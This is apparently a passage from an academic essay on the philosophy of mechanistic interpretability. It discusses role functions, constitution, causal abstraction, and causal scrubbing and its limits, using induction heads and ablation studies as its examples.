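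Weber (2026), in *Causal Role Theories*, notes that Cummins deliberately made functions relative to researchers' explanatory interests. On Cummins's account, a part's function also doesn't explain why the part exists. For example, the heart's function of pumping blood doesn't explain why some organisms have hearts, and an attention head's function of copying tokens doesn't explain why training produced it. The account is also very permissive, because a part can have a function in any analysis that adequately explains a capacity. Which functions a part has therefore depends on what makes an analysis adequate.

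Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, makes the notion stricter by tying it to mechanisms. A part's function then includes its place in the mechanism's organisation in space and time, and in its hierarchy of levels. In the two-layer transformer, the induction head must copy "ley", come after the previous-token head, and read what that head wrote.

On a mechanistic account, a part helps to constitute a larger mechanism. Constitution, as Wright and colleagues point out, relates a part to a whole, and a part can differ from the whole. A piston weighs less than its engine but still has a role in it. An induction head can likewise be a component of in-context learning even if the two differ in many ways, so the argument from Leibniz's law doesn't apply to this claim. Evidence against the claim would have to show that changing the head makes no difference to the ability,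 even with possible backups disabled.

One can also say that a part realizes a function, meaning that it carries out the function in this system. The aligned slots realize being unlocked in Lewis's lock, and a magnetic catch might realize it in another. Such a claim is compatible with multiple realization, so finding a different mechanism elsewhere doesn't refute it.

Causal abstraction replaces identity with a mapping between an algorithm's steps and a network's activations. Williams and colleagues see it as a formal version of the idea that high-level and low-level descriptions can serve different explanatory goals. The mapping requires only that corresponding interventions on the algorithm and the network have matching effects, so a neuron's weights or position can't count against it. Sutter and colleagues showed that the mapping still has to be restricted.

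### Swapping things that should be equivalent

Causal scrubbing resembles the test from Leibniz's law more closely than any of these accounts do, though this resemblance is an interpretation and not part of the method. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues replace activations with others that mean the same thing according to the hypothesis being tested, and measure whether the network performs as well as before.

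In their introductory example, the input contains three numbers, and the hypothesis is that activation A represents whether the first number is greater than 3. One input has the numbers 5, 6 and 7, and another has 8, 0 and 4. Both 5 and 8 are greater than 3, so the hypothesis implies that A's values on these two inputs are interchangeable. If a researcher runs the network on the first input but gives A its value from the second, performance should hardly change. The algorithm makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows.

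Both tests check whether exchanging things that are supposedly the same makes a difference. But scrubbing exchanges two activations of one part, rather than a part and its function, and the activations need to be equivalent only for one behaviour on one set of inputs. Scrubbing also measures the degree of success, so it is more useful for hypotheses that are nearly right.

Chan and colleagues say that their method checks only whether inputs with the same value under the hypothesis are interchangeable, and that it can't eliminate every incorrect hypothesis. For example, it can't distinguish "greater than 3" from "not greater than 3", because both divide the inputs into the same two groups. A hypothesis that claims too much can also pass. Suppose a researcher says that A represents the exact value of the first number, when it represents only whether that number is greater than 3. The test then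 allows the researcher to swap activations only between inputs with the same first number. Those swaps never change whether the number is greater than 3, so the test doesn't reveal the mistake.

### Information, use and role

Even a well-designed comparison is uninformative if it compares the wrong properties. Hu and colleagues propose principles for inferring mechanisms from observations, two of which help in choosing what to compare. They also warn that every such inference depends on how researchers take measurements. For example, the results of activation swapping can change with how researchers corrupt the input and score success.

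A part of a system can represent information that the system doesn't use. Researchers can tell what category of object a person is looking at from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. Language models can similarly encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require. So if a neuron and a network's cat detector both carry information about cats, this is very weak evidence that they are the same.

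The other principle separates causal relevance from causal role. A part is causally relevant if interfering with it changes the behaviour, while its role is what it contributes to that behaviour. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but the birds recover from permanent damage to the same region. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that the region feeds, so the immediate effect doesn't isolate what the region itself does. Ablating an attention head can likewise disturb the components that the head feeds, so the resulting change in behaviour may not show what the head itself does.

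To identify a role, researchers should state the operation they think the part performs and derive predictions that don't follow from other accounts, including predictions about what should stay the same. On the simple account, the induction head finds "ley" by reading what the previous-token head wrote there. If that is right, removing only that information should stop the induction head from attending to "ley". The head should still be able to copy, so if a researcher forces it to attend to "ley", it should still raise that token's score. This combination of results would fit far fewer accounts of the head than a general loss of performance after an ablation would.
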